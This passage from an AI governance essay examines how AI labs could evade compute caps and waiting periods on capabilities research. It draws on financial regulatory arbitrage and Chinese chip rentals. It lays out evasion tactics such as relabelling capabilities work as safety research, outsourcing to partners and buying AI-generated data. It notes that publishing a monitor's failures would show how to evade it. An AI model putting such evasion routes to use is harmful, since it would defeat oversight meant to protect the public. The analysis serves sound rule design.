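Keppo and Korte found that the restricted activity shrank while the risk that Congress cared about stayed the same. This doesn't show that banks relabelled forbidden trades, and it covers a period before the rule fully applied. According to the slides, full compliance was not expected to be required until 2017. A lab could produce a similar result if its reported capabilities share fell to 15% while its models improved as fast as before.

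Falato, Iercosan and Zikes (2019) report results more favourable to the rule in *Banks as Regulated Traders*. They used confidential regulatory data to estimate how banks' weekly trading profits moved with the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. American banks had large trading exposures to the stock market before the rule and reduced them afterwards. The result held when they used the staggered introduction of reporting requirements to isolate the rule's effect. Their evidence is more direct on trading, while Keppo and Korte's concerns whether the banks as a whole became safer. Together, the findings suggest that a purpose test can change the restricted activity without achieving the wider aim.

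In 2019 the regulators relaxed the test. They stopped presuming that positions held for less than 60 days were proprietary trading, and began presuming that positions held for longer were not. They also agreed to presume that a market-making desk was serving expected client demand if it stayed within internal limits that the bank had set for that purpose. Banks that traded less got lighter duties. The regulators wanted a clearer and less burdensome rule, and honest banks had a reasonable complaint about having to prove their motives for each trade. But the change also let banks decide part of what counts as market-making.

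### Safety research that makes models more capable

An auditor who applies a safety exemption has to decide what an experiment was for, much as a bank examiner had to decide what a bond purchase was for. This is harder in AI research, because an experiment is often meant to improve both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers who were worried about safety contributed much to this technique, and it also helped turn raw language models into useful products.

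Automating safety research raises the same difficulty. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety, roughly as long as two human researchers did. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. An agent that can propose and test hypotheses about safety can probably do the same for training methods, so a lab that trained better agents for safety research would also be automating capabilities research.

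The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and expects regulators to struggle to separate the two because the companies know much more about the work. In Gan's model, the mixture matters even when nobody cheats. The model's regulator loses little by fixing the safety share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. If it does, the regulator has to learn how large the side effect is before it can tell which allocations are acceptable.

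Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait classifies research by its aim. A researcher who knows that safety projects get the new model first has a reason to state a safety aim, which is easy to write down in advance.

Dean and Larsen's cap classifies work by its effect on capabilities, but their wording is inconsistent. They count a job as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", yet their category of non-capabilities research allows "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and their safety category for internal inference allows side effects that aren't "significant". An experiment that makes the next model slightly better therefore fits the definitions of both capabilities and non-capabilities work. A company's lawyers would quickly notice this and could correctly say that the text supports the non-capabilities label.

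In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition under which restricting these activities would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or reframe their work to escape the restriction. They also want the definition to be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how it applies.

They point out that the easiest way to meet those conditions is to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies with computing power for safety and allows outsiders access to the models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. But they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let useful capabilities work go uncounted. They ignore activities that use little computing power. If auditors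 found the definition too hard to apply, they would consider removing the exemptions for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

Counting doubtful work against the cap is a sensible response to relabelling, since it puts the burden of doubt on the company. But it could reduce safety research. If a safety experiment with a small capabilities benefit counts against the cap, it competes for chips with experiments meant only to improve the model. A lab under commercial pressure would probably cut the safety experiment first.

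### Evaluations, products and customers

Safety is only one of the permitted labels. Dean and Larsen list the misclassification of capabilities work among the attacks that worry them most, and they warn that it can happen without explicit deception. For example, a team whose project could reasonably go into either of two categories might pick one because the other is full. A few hundred such choices would make the report badly wrong.

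Evaluation is a convenient label because a test of a model's abilities can also train it. Suppose a lab writes 1,000 automatically graded research problems to find out whether its model is dangerously good at AI research. If the lab then rewards the model for solving them, the same problems train it in AI research. Writing the problems and checking that the grading works may take a lot of computing power, and the lab could record all of it as evaluation before the training starts.

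Product work has political appeal as well. IFP would like any slowdown to move resources from the riskiest automated research towards serving customers, developing new applications and researching safety or resilience. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's computing power from research to inference, and that the investor David Sacks has similarly argued for spending computing power on great products. Leicht also thinks that limits on inputs "seem fairly easy to game". For example, a lab that trains a better coding agent to sell can also use it to do engineering for its own research, and would have every reason to describe the training as product development.

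Serving customers is the largest category, so a small misstatement there can hide a lot of capabilities work. Dean and Larsen's cap covers customer traffic that a lab trains on, even if the lab paraphrases the output first. Otherwise, a lab could rewrite the output and truthfully say that it had not trained on what customers received. Under the AI Futures Project's simpler July proposal, labs would agree not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from serving outsiders. Auditors would not have to trace which conversations had influenced which model, but labs would lose an honest way to learn from customers' complaints.

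A lab's own staff can also pose as customers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says that anyone verifying a waiting period must distinguish internal from external work. They must also check that publicly available models are not doing AI research that then finds its way back into the company. If a lab releases a new model to the public during its waiting period, a researcher could open an ordinary account, pay the ordinary price and ask the model to debug a training run. The logs would show a customer request. (Sending the work to a separate firm is a different move, with its own history in finance.)

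### What 50,000 chips would buy

Suppose the example lab runs capabilities experiments on 50,000 H100-equivalents and reports the work as safety research. The totals in its reports to the auditor still add up, and every job listed did run.

| Use | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 110,000 | 60,000 |
| Everything else | 740,000 | 740,000 |

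The lab's true capabilities share is 20%, above the 15% cap. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress is about 1.14 times as fast as it would be if the lab complied honestly, assuming its research labour stays the same, and 1.33 times as fast if the extra chips also bring a third more labour. The lab has also cut its real non-capabilities research by 45%, so the exemption meant to encourage safety work has reduced it.

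If the lab instead relabelled at the Chinese rate, 24.2% of its reported non-capabilities research would actually be other work. That work would use about 27,000 chips, enough to speed up progress by about 8% with the same labour.

The waiting period makes the safety label even more valuable, because a project labelled as safety can use the new model from the day its training ends. For 90 days, the 50,000 relabelled chips run with a better research agent than the 150,000 openly declared chips, which still run with the old one.

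An auditor would have a good chance of seeing the relabelled projects. If the 30 projects in Dean and Larsen's random sample come from the 110,000 chips in the lab's non-capabilities research, about 14 will be relabelled capabilities work, and there is almost no chance of drawing none. The lab would therefore need descriptions that persuade an auditor who is looking at the project itself. It could describe an experiment on longer reasoning as a study of whether reasoning stays readable, and a search for better training data as a study of harmful data.

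Imprecise numbers also help the lab. Dean and Larsen expect a 6% error even from thorough auditing. If that is a share of the lab's total computing power, it comes to 60,000 chips, enough to cover all the relabelled work. They recommend that companies state in their reports that they are not misclassifying capabilities work. This would not settle the borderline cases, but a lab that knowingly misdescribed its work would then be making a false statement rather than interpreting the categories generously.

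### Publishing whatever counts as safety

The AI Futures Project's publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from judging whether work labelled as safety work really is. They would instead check that the results and code are public, which is much easier.

The requirement should deter the example lab, which could earn money from customers with its 50,000 chips instead of using them to make discoveries that every competitor can copy. The deterrent is weaker if the law also sets a minimum for safety research, because the lab then has to use the chips for published work either way, and published capabilities research at least improves its own models. The lab would still give up any lead from its discoveries, but it might choose capabilities research anyway if it placed little value on safety research.

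Publication can also weaken safety research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company might keep its production code and best algorithms out of safety experiments if they would leak. Researchers would then work on older or simpler systems, and their results might not apply to the models that people worry about. The problem seems worst for monitoring research. A realistic test of whether a monitor can catch a misbehaving agent must use the lab's actual monitor, and publishing a full account of its failures would reveal how to evade it.

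The group therefore proposes exceptions. With advance approval, labs could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could also ask an outside auditor to let them withhold more in a particular case. The auditor would have access to the full records and would be instructed to make sure any capabilities progress was disclosed.

With these exceptions, the auditor must again judge what counts as capabilities progress, but only for a few disputed passages instead of a quarter of the lab's computing power, which is a real improvement. The architecture exception looks risky, however, because a change of architecture can be the sort of advance a lab would want to keep to itself.

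A regulator who wants to slow AI progress has another reason to hesitate about requiring publication: if capabilities work slips into the safety allocation despite the deterrent, publication spreads it to everyone, including labs in countries with no cap. The July proposal says one advantage of a domestic slowdown is that Chinese companies would have worse American algorithms to steal, but its instruction to publish any capabilities progress works against this.

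The group expects safety research to advance capabilities even if it is published. In its modelling, spending 25% of a lab's computing power on safety advances capabilities as much as spending an additional 5% on them directly. If the same ratio held for the example lab, its 110,000 chips of non-capabilities research would advance capabilities as much as 22,000 chips of capabilities research, even if the lab relabelled nothing.

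The AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum at 5% and raise it only once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. For the example lab, even 5% is 50,000 chips, the amount in the table. Under a 15% cap, a regulator would have to accept a third more capabilities computing than the law appeared to allow.

The group offers two other ways to handle the safety allocation. A lab could donate the computing power to outside safety nonprofits, which would make relabelling much harder because the lab would no longer choose the experiments, but the nonprofits might not have access to the lab's newest models. Or the lab could keep its safety work private while auditors checked that it was safety research and estimated how much the lab would gain by using any capabilities insights in its models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum to allow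 for those gains. This would protect the most relevant safety research, but auditors would again have to make the judgement that publication was meant to make unnecessary.

The publication requirement would also apply only to work that the lab classifies as safety research. If the example lab found the requirement too burdensome, it could classify the same experiments on 50,000 chips as product development and publish nothing. Removing the product exemption, as Westover and Sheffield suggest, would therefore matter more if the safety exemption required publication.

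## Moving work to another company or country

A lab that relabels its research must defend the new label to an auditor. It could avoid this by paying another company to do the research. The lab's report would then be complete and accurately labelled, because the experiments would run on chips that the report doesn't cover. This works if the rule doesn't apply to the other company and the lab still directs the work and gets the results.

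Corporate groups have moved debts, assets and profits this way for decades. Similarly, some AI developers that could not lawfully buy certain American chips have rented them abroad.

### A subsidiary that was not a subsidiary

British company law requires a parent company to include its subsidiaries in its published accounts, so that it cannot hide losses or debts in a separate company. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on B's board. McBarnet describes a device called the orphan subsidiary, which met neither test.

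Suppose A buys all of B's ordinary shares, which make up half the equity, and A's bank buys the other half as preference shares. Each appoints three directors. A now owns exactly half of B and appoints half of its board, so B is not its subsidiary. But A's directors have two votes each and the bank's have one, so A wins every disputed vote six to three. A can have B borrow heavily to buy another business, and the debt will not appear in A's group accounts. Well-known companies routinely used this device in the 1980s.

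In 1989 Parliament changed the definition so that B counted as A's subsidiary if A had a participating interest in B and actually dominated it, by whatever means. The new test covered the double votes, but it was harder to apply than counting shares, because dominance depends on how people behave at B's board meetings.

### What a bank saved by using a conduit

Banks used separate companies on a much larger scale before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A bank must fund part of its assets with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before the bank's creditors lose anything. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders, so a bank can gain by holding assets where this requirement doesn't apply.

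In *Securitization without risk transfer* (2013), Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez studied conduits, companies that banks set up to hold mortgages, loans and other assets. A conduit typically bought assets that took three to five years to repay, and paid for them by selling investors commercial paper, a short-term debt it had to repay within about 30 days. It therefore had to keep selling new paper to repay the old.

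Investors bought the paper because the bank guaranteed it. Under a credit guarantee, the bank promised to repay them whatever happened to the conduit's assets, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank promised to repay them only while the assets were not in default. American regulators saw this as cover for temporary cash shortages rather than bad loans, so they required no capital for it at first, and from 2004 only a tenth of what a credit guarantee required.

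The banks defined default so that it would almost never happen before investors could be repaid. The definition usually depended on a credit rating or a rate of missed payments, both of which change slowly, while half of the outstanding paper was due within 28 days. Investors who heard bad news could stop buying new paper, and the bank would repay them before the assets officially defaulted.

If a bank has to hold capital equal to 8% of its assets, the choice of arrangement has the following effect on $100 million of assets:

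| Arrangement | Capital required | Who bears a $5 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Assets on the bank's balance sheet | $8 million | The bank |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $8 million | The bank |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before the 2004 rule | None | Almost always the bank |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, after the 2004 rule | $0.8 million | Almost always the bank |

The bank holds at least $7.2 million less capital but keeps nearly all the risk. A 5% loss on the assets would be more than six times the capital it held against them.

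Investors stopped buying the conduits' commercial paper in August 2007, when $1.3 trillion of it was outstanding. By the end of 2008, only 2.5% of it had defaulted, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee had been repaid in full. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

American banks also had to meet a simpler limit on their total assets, so they needed to keep the conduits off their balance sheets. After Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001, the Financial Accounting Standards Board moved to require companies to consolidate the entities they controlled, counting those entities' assets and debts as their own. But a bank could still leave out a conduit if it sold the conduit's expected loss. Expected loss is the chance of default multiplied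 by the loss in a default, and for highly rated assets it was tiny. Banks sold notes worth about $100,000 for every $100 million of assets and kept the risk of a large loss. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper, and less than $1 billion of conduit assets remained on its balance sheet.

Banks might have had other reasons to use conduits, such as cheap funding. To separate the motives, Acharya and colleagues compared banks by their ratio of equity to assets. Banks with lower ratios made more use of conduits with liquidity guarantees, but no more use of those with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but together with the comparison of guarantees they make a strong case that saving capital was a main motive.

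### The 2010 consolidation standards

New American accounting standards took effect for most companies at the start of 2010. They require a company to consolidate a vehicle if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and an obligation to bear losses, or a right to benefits, that could be significant to the vehicle. A bank that chose a conduit's assets and guaranteed its debts met both conditions. Selling the expected loss no longer helped, because the bank could still suffer a large unexpected loss.

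After a short transition, banking regulators also withdrew an exclusion they had granted in 2004. It had let banks leave conduit assets out of the main capital calculation even if accounting rules made them consolidate the conduits. Withdrawing it mattered as much as the accounting change. Most European regulators had granted a similar exclusion when new accounting standards brought conduits onto European banks' balance sheets. Consolidation in the accounts tightens a limit only if the regulator applies the limit to the consolidated group.

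American banks brought several hundred billion dollars of assets back onto their balance sheets in 2010, including a large volume of credit card loans. Investors had already fled the conduits, though, so the standards didn't end the conduit boom. The standards also left a gap, because two unrelated companies that truly share power over a vehicle don't have to consolidate it. Sharing power means that neither company can direct the vehicle without the other's consent.

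### Profits in Bermuda and swaps in London

Moving work across a border gives a corporate group more options, because two countries may define the same company differently. The Double Irish, a tax structure that several American technology companies used, relied on differing rules for where a company is resident. American law based residence on where a company was incorporated, while Irish law allowed some companies incorporated in Ireland to count as resident where they were managed. Such a company, if managed from Bermuda, was therefore resident in neither country for tax purposes.

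Suppose an American software group gives such a company the foreign rights to its software. That company licenses the rights to a second Irish company, run from Dublin, which sells to European customers. The Dublin company earns €100 million, spends €10 million on ordinary costs, and pays €80 million in royalties to the company run from Bermuda. Ireland taxes the remaining €10 million at 12.5% and collects €1.25 million. Without the royalties, it would have collected €11.25 million. Bermuda had no corporate income tax, and the group could put off American tax by keeping the money abroad.

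The group could also choose to have American tax authorities treat the two Irish companies as one. The royalty then no longer existed for American tax purposes, which avoided a rule that would have taxed it immediately. The group could therefore treat the companies as separate or as one, depending on which saved tax, without moving its engineers out of California.

Ireland changed its tax residence rule for new companies from 2015 and gave existing ones until the end of 2020. A tax treaty with Malta overrode the new rule, so some groups could still use a company run from there until the two governments agreed to close that route. Governments later agreed on a global minimum tax, which depends much less on where a company is resident.

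American banks used their London affiliates to avoid American rules on swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. During the financial crisis, losses at a London unit of the insurer AIG had helped to bring down its American parent, which had guaranteed the unit's contracts. In 2013, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American swaps regulator, therefore extended many of its rules to foreign affiliates whose swaps an American parent guaranteed. Large banks responded by removing the guarantee from many swaps between their London affiliates and other non-American firms, which put those swaps outside many of the American rules.

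In the banks' defence, the American parent's legal risk did fall, because a trading partner without a guarantee has no legal claim on the parent. But a parent may still rescue an affiliate to protect its own reputation, as Citigroup had done in 2007 when it took back a group of investment vehicles that it had no legal duty to support.

In 2016, the CFTC applied its rules on collateral for some swaps to foreign affiliates that an American parent consolidated in its accounts, whether or not the parent guaranteed the swaps. In 2020, it chose a narrower test for its general cross-border rules. That test excludes affiliates that the Federal Reserve already supervises as part of an American banking group, so it mostly excludes the affiliates of the largest banks. The CFTC excluded them because another regulator was already watching their risk, but as a result many of the CFTC's own rules still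 did not apply to them.

### Chinese developers and rented chips

Chinese AI developers' use of overseas chips is a documented case of AI companies moving work to another company or country. The rule involved restricted exports rather than automated research, but it raised the same problem because a developer can use a chip without owning it.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell them to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restates this requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese developer could not avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary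 in Singapore, but it could rent chips from a Singaporean company that it did not own. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the business magazine Caijing (财经), describes how common renting computing power abroad had become. Data-centre professionals told the magazine that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training models abroad and running them at home. Training needs the most powerful chips, but weaker ones can handle customers' requests. The article says renting was mostly lawful, but that a company broke the law if it used a foreign shell company to hide who controlled it and lied to the supplier. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said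 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get round American controls.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips through European cloud companies, and American law did not stop those companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Less than a week later, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) cited three people who said that Chinese companies were trying to rent capacity before Washington tightened the rules.

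Washington did so on November 19. BIS (2026) gives the purpose as ensuring that companies cannot circumvent existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power "to or for" companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out several features that would also be useful in a limit on AI research:

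- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure on which an H100 scores about 15,800. This makes the limit about 760 H100s.
- The threshold applies to linked data centres together if they share resources and work as a unified whole.
- The rule covers later changes of use, so a data centre cannot import chips for local customers and then freely switch them to a Chinese developer.
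- Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also puts pressure on the countries that host the data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. The US government may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

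Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips at an Indonesian data centre within days of the announcement, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. So the rule affected at least one large deal, but after only a few weeks it is too early to tell whether developers will find another route. Morrison Foerster already advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That may be honest compliance, but it could also keep each site below the threshold.

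BIS took three years to extend its test from companies that buy chips to companies that use them, partly for legal reasons, since it had to depart from its own published advice. The government and the industry may still disagree about whether earlier rentals broke the law, because Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims on this point contestable.

### How a lab could use outsiders

A lab under a compute cap could move capabilities research to another company or country in several ways. The prediction that labs would do so is an inference from finance and from the Chinese rentals.

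A lab could not escape a well-written cap just by renting chips. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic already rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so a cap on only the chips they own would miss a large part of their research. Dean and Larsen propose that a company log all the computing power it "uses", which includes rented chips. A lab that wanted to escape the cap would therefore make the cloud company the user. Instead of renting 10,000 chips and running experiments on them, it would hire the cloud company to find a better training recipe and deliver the result.

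An engineering contractor could do the same job. McBarnet mentions a similar arrangement in the North Sea oil industry, where employers transferred British staff to overseas agencies to avoid national insurance. A lab could also encourage some of its researchers to leave and start a company, then buy 49% of it and take an exclusive licence to whatever they discover. Two labs could set up a joint venture that each half-owns and neither can direct alone, which would escape a test like the one in the 2010 accounting standard. If the cap covered only work done inside the United States, a lab could give the research to a foreign subsidiary and keep its managers in California.

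Buying data may be the easiest way to move work outside the lab. Generating practice problems and solutions with AI can take a lot of computing power. The AI Futures Project points out that an outside company could generate the material, grade it, and send back only the best examples. The lab's logs would show only a delivery of files. The group's best guess at a remedy is for labs to agree not to buy any AI-generated data.

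During a waiting period, a lab can't use its new model for capabilities research, but a contractor with a customer account can, unless the rule covers work on the lab's behalf. Lifland adds that an auditor would have to check whether a lab was using other companies' released models for its own AI research. If the waiting period covered only each lab's own new model, two labs that released models at about the same time could each use the other's for research. Anthropic's 14-day promise applies to models that Anthropic has trained, so it wouldn't prevent this. Amodei's proposed law is better on this point because it would restrict the use of a frontier model without specifying who trained it.

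A lab can move work elsewhere without planning to evade a cap. The cap makes the lab's own research chips scarce, so a manager who needs training data will naturally look at what a supplier charges. Dean and Larsen list using outside computing and misclassifying work among their main worries, and want each company to state in its report that it does neither.

Trade secrets are an obstacle to outsourcing this work. A contractor can't improve a lab's training recipe without seeing it, whereas a conduit could hold mortgages without learning anything valuable about the bank. The lab would be giving its most valuable knowledge to people who might sell it or join a rival. It is therefore less likely to share secrets with an ordinary cloud company than to use a company run by former colleagues, or to buy data that a supplier can make without knowing how the lab will use it.

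### What 100,000 outside chips would buy

Suppose the cap counts only the lab's own use, and the example lab arranges for a partner to run capabilities research on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The lab chooses the experiments and receives the results, but the partner employs the staff and launches the jobs. The partner might supply the chips itself, or the lab might transfer 100,000 of its own, perhaps from the 510,000 that the cap had forced it to take off capabilities research.

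| | No partner | Partner supplies the chips | Lab transfers its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the lab's report | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Capabilities chips allowed by the 15% cap | 150,000 | 150,000 | 135,000 |
| Capabilities chips at the partner | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total capabilities chips | 150,000 | 250,000 | 235,000 |
| Speed of software progress, same labour | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.22 |

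The speeds come from Greenblatt's formula. If the partner's chips also run enough agents to increase research labour in the same proportion, progress is 1.67 times as fast in the second column and 1.57 times as fast in the third.

If the regulator consolidated the partner with the lab, both arrangements would exceed the cap by 85,000 chips. In the second column, the combined companies would have 1.1 million chips and could use 165,000 for capabilities. In the third, they would have 1 million and could use 150,000.

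As with relabelled safety work, the partner could use the lab's new model throughout the 90-day wait if the rule covered only the lab's own use.

Paying the partner would leave a record. The partner's chips would supply 33.6 million hours of computing in each two-week reporting period. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the lab would owe about $67 million per period, or $1.75 billion a year. An auditor who read the lab's invoices as well as its computing logs would notice a bill of that size. The lab could make it less obvious by paying in shares or in free use of its models, so the auditor would need to see those contracts too.

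### A test of control and benefit

The 2010 accounting standard's two tests, for power and for significant losses or benefits, are the right ones, but they apply to a whole entity. A conduit existed for its sponsor, but a contractor may have 20 clients, so a compute cap would need to count individual projects as well as companies. All capabilities research at a company that a lab controlled would count toward the lab's cap. At other companies, only the projects that the lab directed and benefited from would count.

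A lab directs a project if it chooses the experiments, can stop them, or supplies something they depend on, such as an unreleased model, private code or its own researchers. It counts as benefiting if it gets the results earlier or on better terms than others, for example through an exclusive licence or an option to buy the company. The regulator would have to look at what people did as well as what they signed. The orphan subsidiary passed a test of share ownership and board appointments, and the swap affiliates passed a test that depended on a written guarantee.

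The test would also have to add together the chips of all a lab's partners, or the lab could hire ten partners with 10,000 chips each. It should cover changes of use, as the remote-access rule does, and should count a joint venture's research against its owners even if none of them controls it alone. Dividing the venture's chips among its owners in proportion to their stakes would be simple, but it would encourage a lab to take a small stake with unusually generous rights to the results, so the test would have to count those rights too.

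Purchased data needs its own rule, because a supplier may produce it before any lab asks for it, and the lab would then benefit without having directed the work. The AI Futures Project proposes a ban on buying AI-generated data, which would deal with this. A milder rule could require the seller to disclose how much computing power it used to produce the data, and count that amount against the buyer's cap.

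Consolidation can also help a lab evade a cap that is set as a percentage. Suppose the example lab buys a cloud business with 400,000 chips that only serve customers. The group now has 1.4 million chips, so the 15% cap rises from 150,000 chips to 210,000, and the lab can use 60,000 more for capabilities research without moving any work outside. A regulator could prevent this by counting an affiliate's capabilities research but leaving its other chips out of the total.

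Auditors would need to see the partner's logs, and a regulator may have no authority over a foreign partner. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has influence over foreign data-centre operators because they want to buy American chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, requires applicants for certain chip licences to list some remote users, including some who are covered because of their ultimate parent company, and requires the recipient to screen its customers. A regulator could also let the lab commission outside research only from partners that open their logs. If a partner refused, the regulator could estimate how much computing power it had used from the price the lab had paid.

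### Customers and suppliers caught by mistake

A broad test would count a lot of ordinary business against a lab's cap. A drug company that uses the lab's model to design molecules might send back bug reports that help improve the next model. The lab benefits, but it didn't direct the work, and it would be absurd to count the drug company's use. A start-up that rents the lab's model to do its own AI research is a harder case. It looks like an orphan subsidiary if the lab has invested in it, gives it early access to models and expects to buy it, but it is a customer if it pays the list price and competes with the lab.

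Cloud companies are the hardest suppliers to classify. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, but it also develops its own frontier models. A test that treated companies as one because of investments and large contracts might count Google's research against Anthropic's cap. Counting only the projects that Anthropic directs would avoid this. Chip designers are also hard to classify, because they often tune their software to train a large customer's models faster. The customer may have requested this work and be the first to use it, but the designer will usually sell the improvement to everyone.

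The proposed ban on AI-generated data would also affect suppliers that aren't trying to evade the limits. A company that pays doctors to write medical questions may let them use a chatbot to correct their grammar. A publisher's archive may contain articles that journalists drafted with AI. Programmers now write so much code with AI that few sellers of code could promise that theirs included no AI output. A workable ban would probably apply only to data produced mostly by an AI model, and lawyers would dispute what counts as "mostly".

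Outside evaluators need an exception too. METR runs an unreleased model and tells the lab what is wrong with it, so its work depends on the lab's model and may help improve the next one. Counting that work against the cap would give the lab a reason to allow fewer tests.

A test based on ownership, like the one in the remote-access rule, can cover companies that don't develop frontier AI. Volvo Cars, for example, is a Swedish manufacturer with a Chinese parent company. If it rented more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to simulate crashes, its cloud provider could need a licence. BIS has made one exception for ordinary business, which covers the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

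A regulator could protect more of these companies by exempting services that a supplier sells to everyone on the same terms, and research that a partner publishes. A lab would then try to make its arrangements qualify. Its supplier could publish a price list that only the lab could afford, or its research partner could release results a year after giving them to the lab. The regulator would therefore need to require that an exempt supplier have other substantial customers, and that the lab receive a partner's results no earlier than anyone else.

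## Staying under thresholds and timing the measurement

A lab that hands research to a partner has to pay the partner and trust it with secrets. It could avoid both by keeping the research in-house. It could then label the research accurately and arrange it around how the regulator measures. If the regulator measured on a known day, the lab could comply on that day only. If the rule covered only work above a certain size, the lab could split its work into smaller pieces.

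Banks have done the first of these for years, and economists have measured it closely. The clearest case of designing to a threshold comes from the AI industry.

### Lehman's quarter-ends

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, published its leverage at the end of each quarter. Leverage is roughly the ratio of a bank's assets to its shareholders' money. From mid-2007 investors wanted that ratio to fall, but Lehman held many property loans it could sell only at a heavy loss.

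Lehman turned to repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short loans in the form of a sale. A bank sells bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. Accountants normally treat this as borrowing, so the bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet and its obligation to repay counts as debt. In a deal it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, a bigger margin than usual. Lehman argued that this margin made the deal a true sale, so it took the bonds off its balance sheet and recorded no debt.

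*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the court examiner's account of the bankruptcy, explains how Lehman used Repo 105 to lower its published leverage ratio. Shortly before a quarter ended, Lehman exchanged bonds for cash through Repo 105 and used the cash to pay off other debts. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed again to repay the cash and take the bonds back. A bank with $170 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity, for example, has leverage of 17. If it raises $20 billion this way and uses it to repay other debt, it reports assets of $150 billion and leverage of 15, then returns to 17 a week later when it takes the bonds back.

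| Quarter-end | Repo 105 in use | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had noted that a change of 0.1 in net leverage was usually material. Repo 105 changed it by 1.7 to 1.9.

Lehman could have borrowed more cheaply against the same bonds with an ordinary repo, mostly from the same lenders, which is strong evidence that it wanted the accounting result and not the cash. Bart McDade, who soon became Lehman's president, described Repo 105 in an email as "another drug we r on". Managers set internal rules that required Lehman to keep some Repo 105 deals running throughout the quarter and limited quarter-end use to 120% of the daily average. Valukas could find no business reason for these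 rules except to keep the quarter-end spike from attracting attention. Lehman broke them anyway, and in early 2008 it exceeded its own $25 billion ceiling by about $25 billion.

To treat the transactions as sales, Lehman needed a lawyer's opinion that the bonds had really changed hands, and it could not get one from any American firm. The London firm Linklaters gave one under English law. The letter was addressed to Lehman's European broker for that company's sole benefit, though Lehman could show it to its auditors, and it did not refer to American accounting rules. When an American part of Lehman wanted to use Repo 105, it first transferred its bonds to the London company, which then dealt with the outside lender. ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* relays a press account that found no suggestion that Linklaters had acted in conflict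 with British law. Each step could therefore be defensible even though the published total misled the people who relied on it.

Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 met the accounting standard, because the answer didn't affect the main conclusion. Lehman had told investors that it treated its repos as borrowing, and it had hidden the Repo 105 deals from its own directors, the rating agencies and the government. A court could find Lehman's reports materially misleading even if the accounting was technically correct, so the result is hard to describe as creative compliance, though it may have begun that way.

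### Shrinking for a few days

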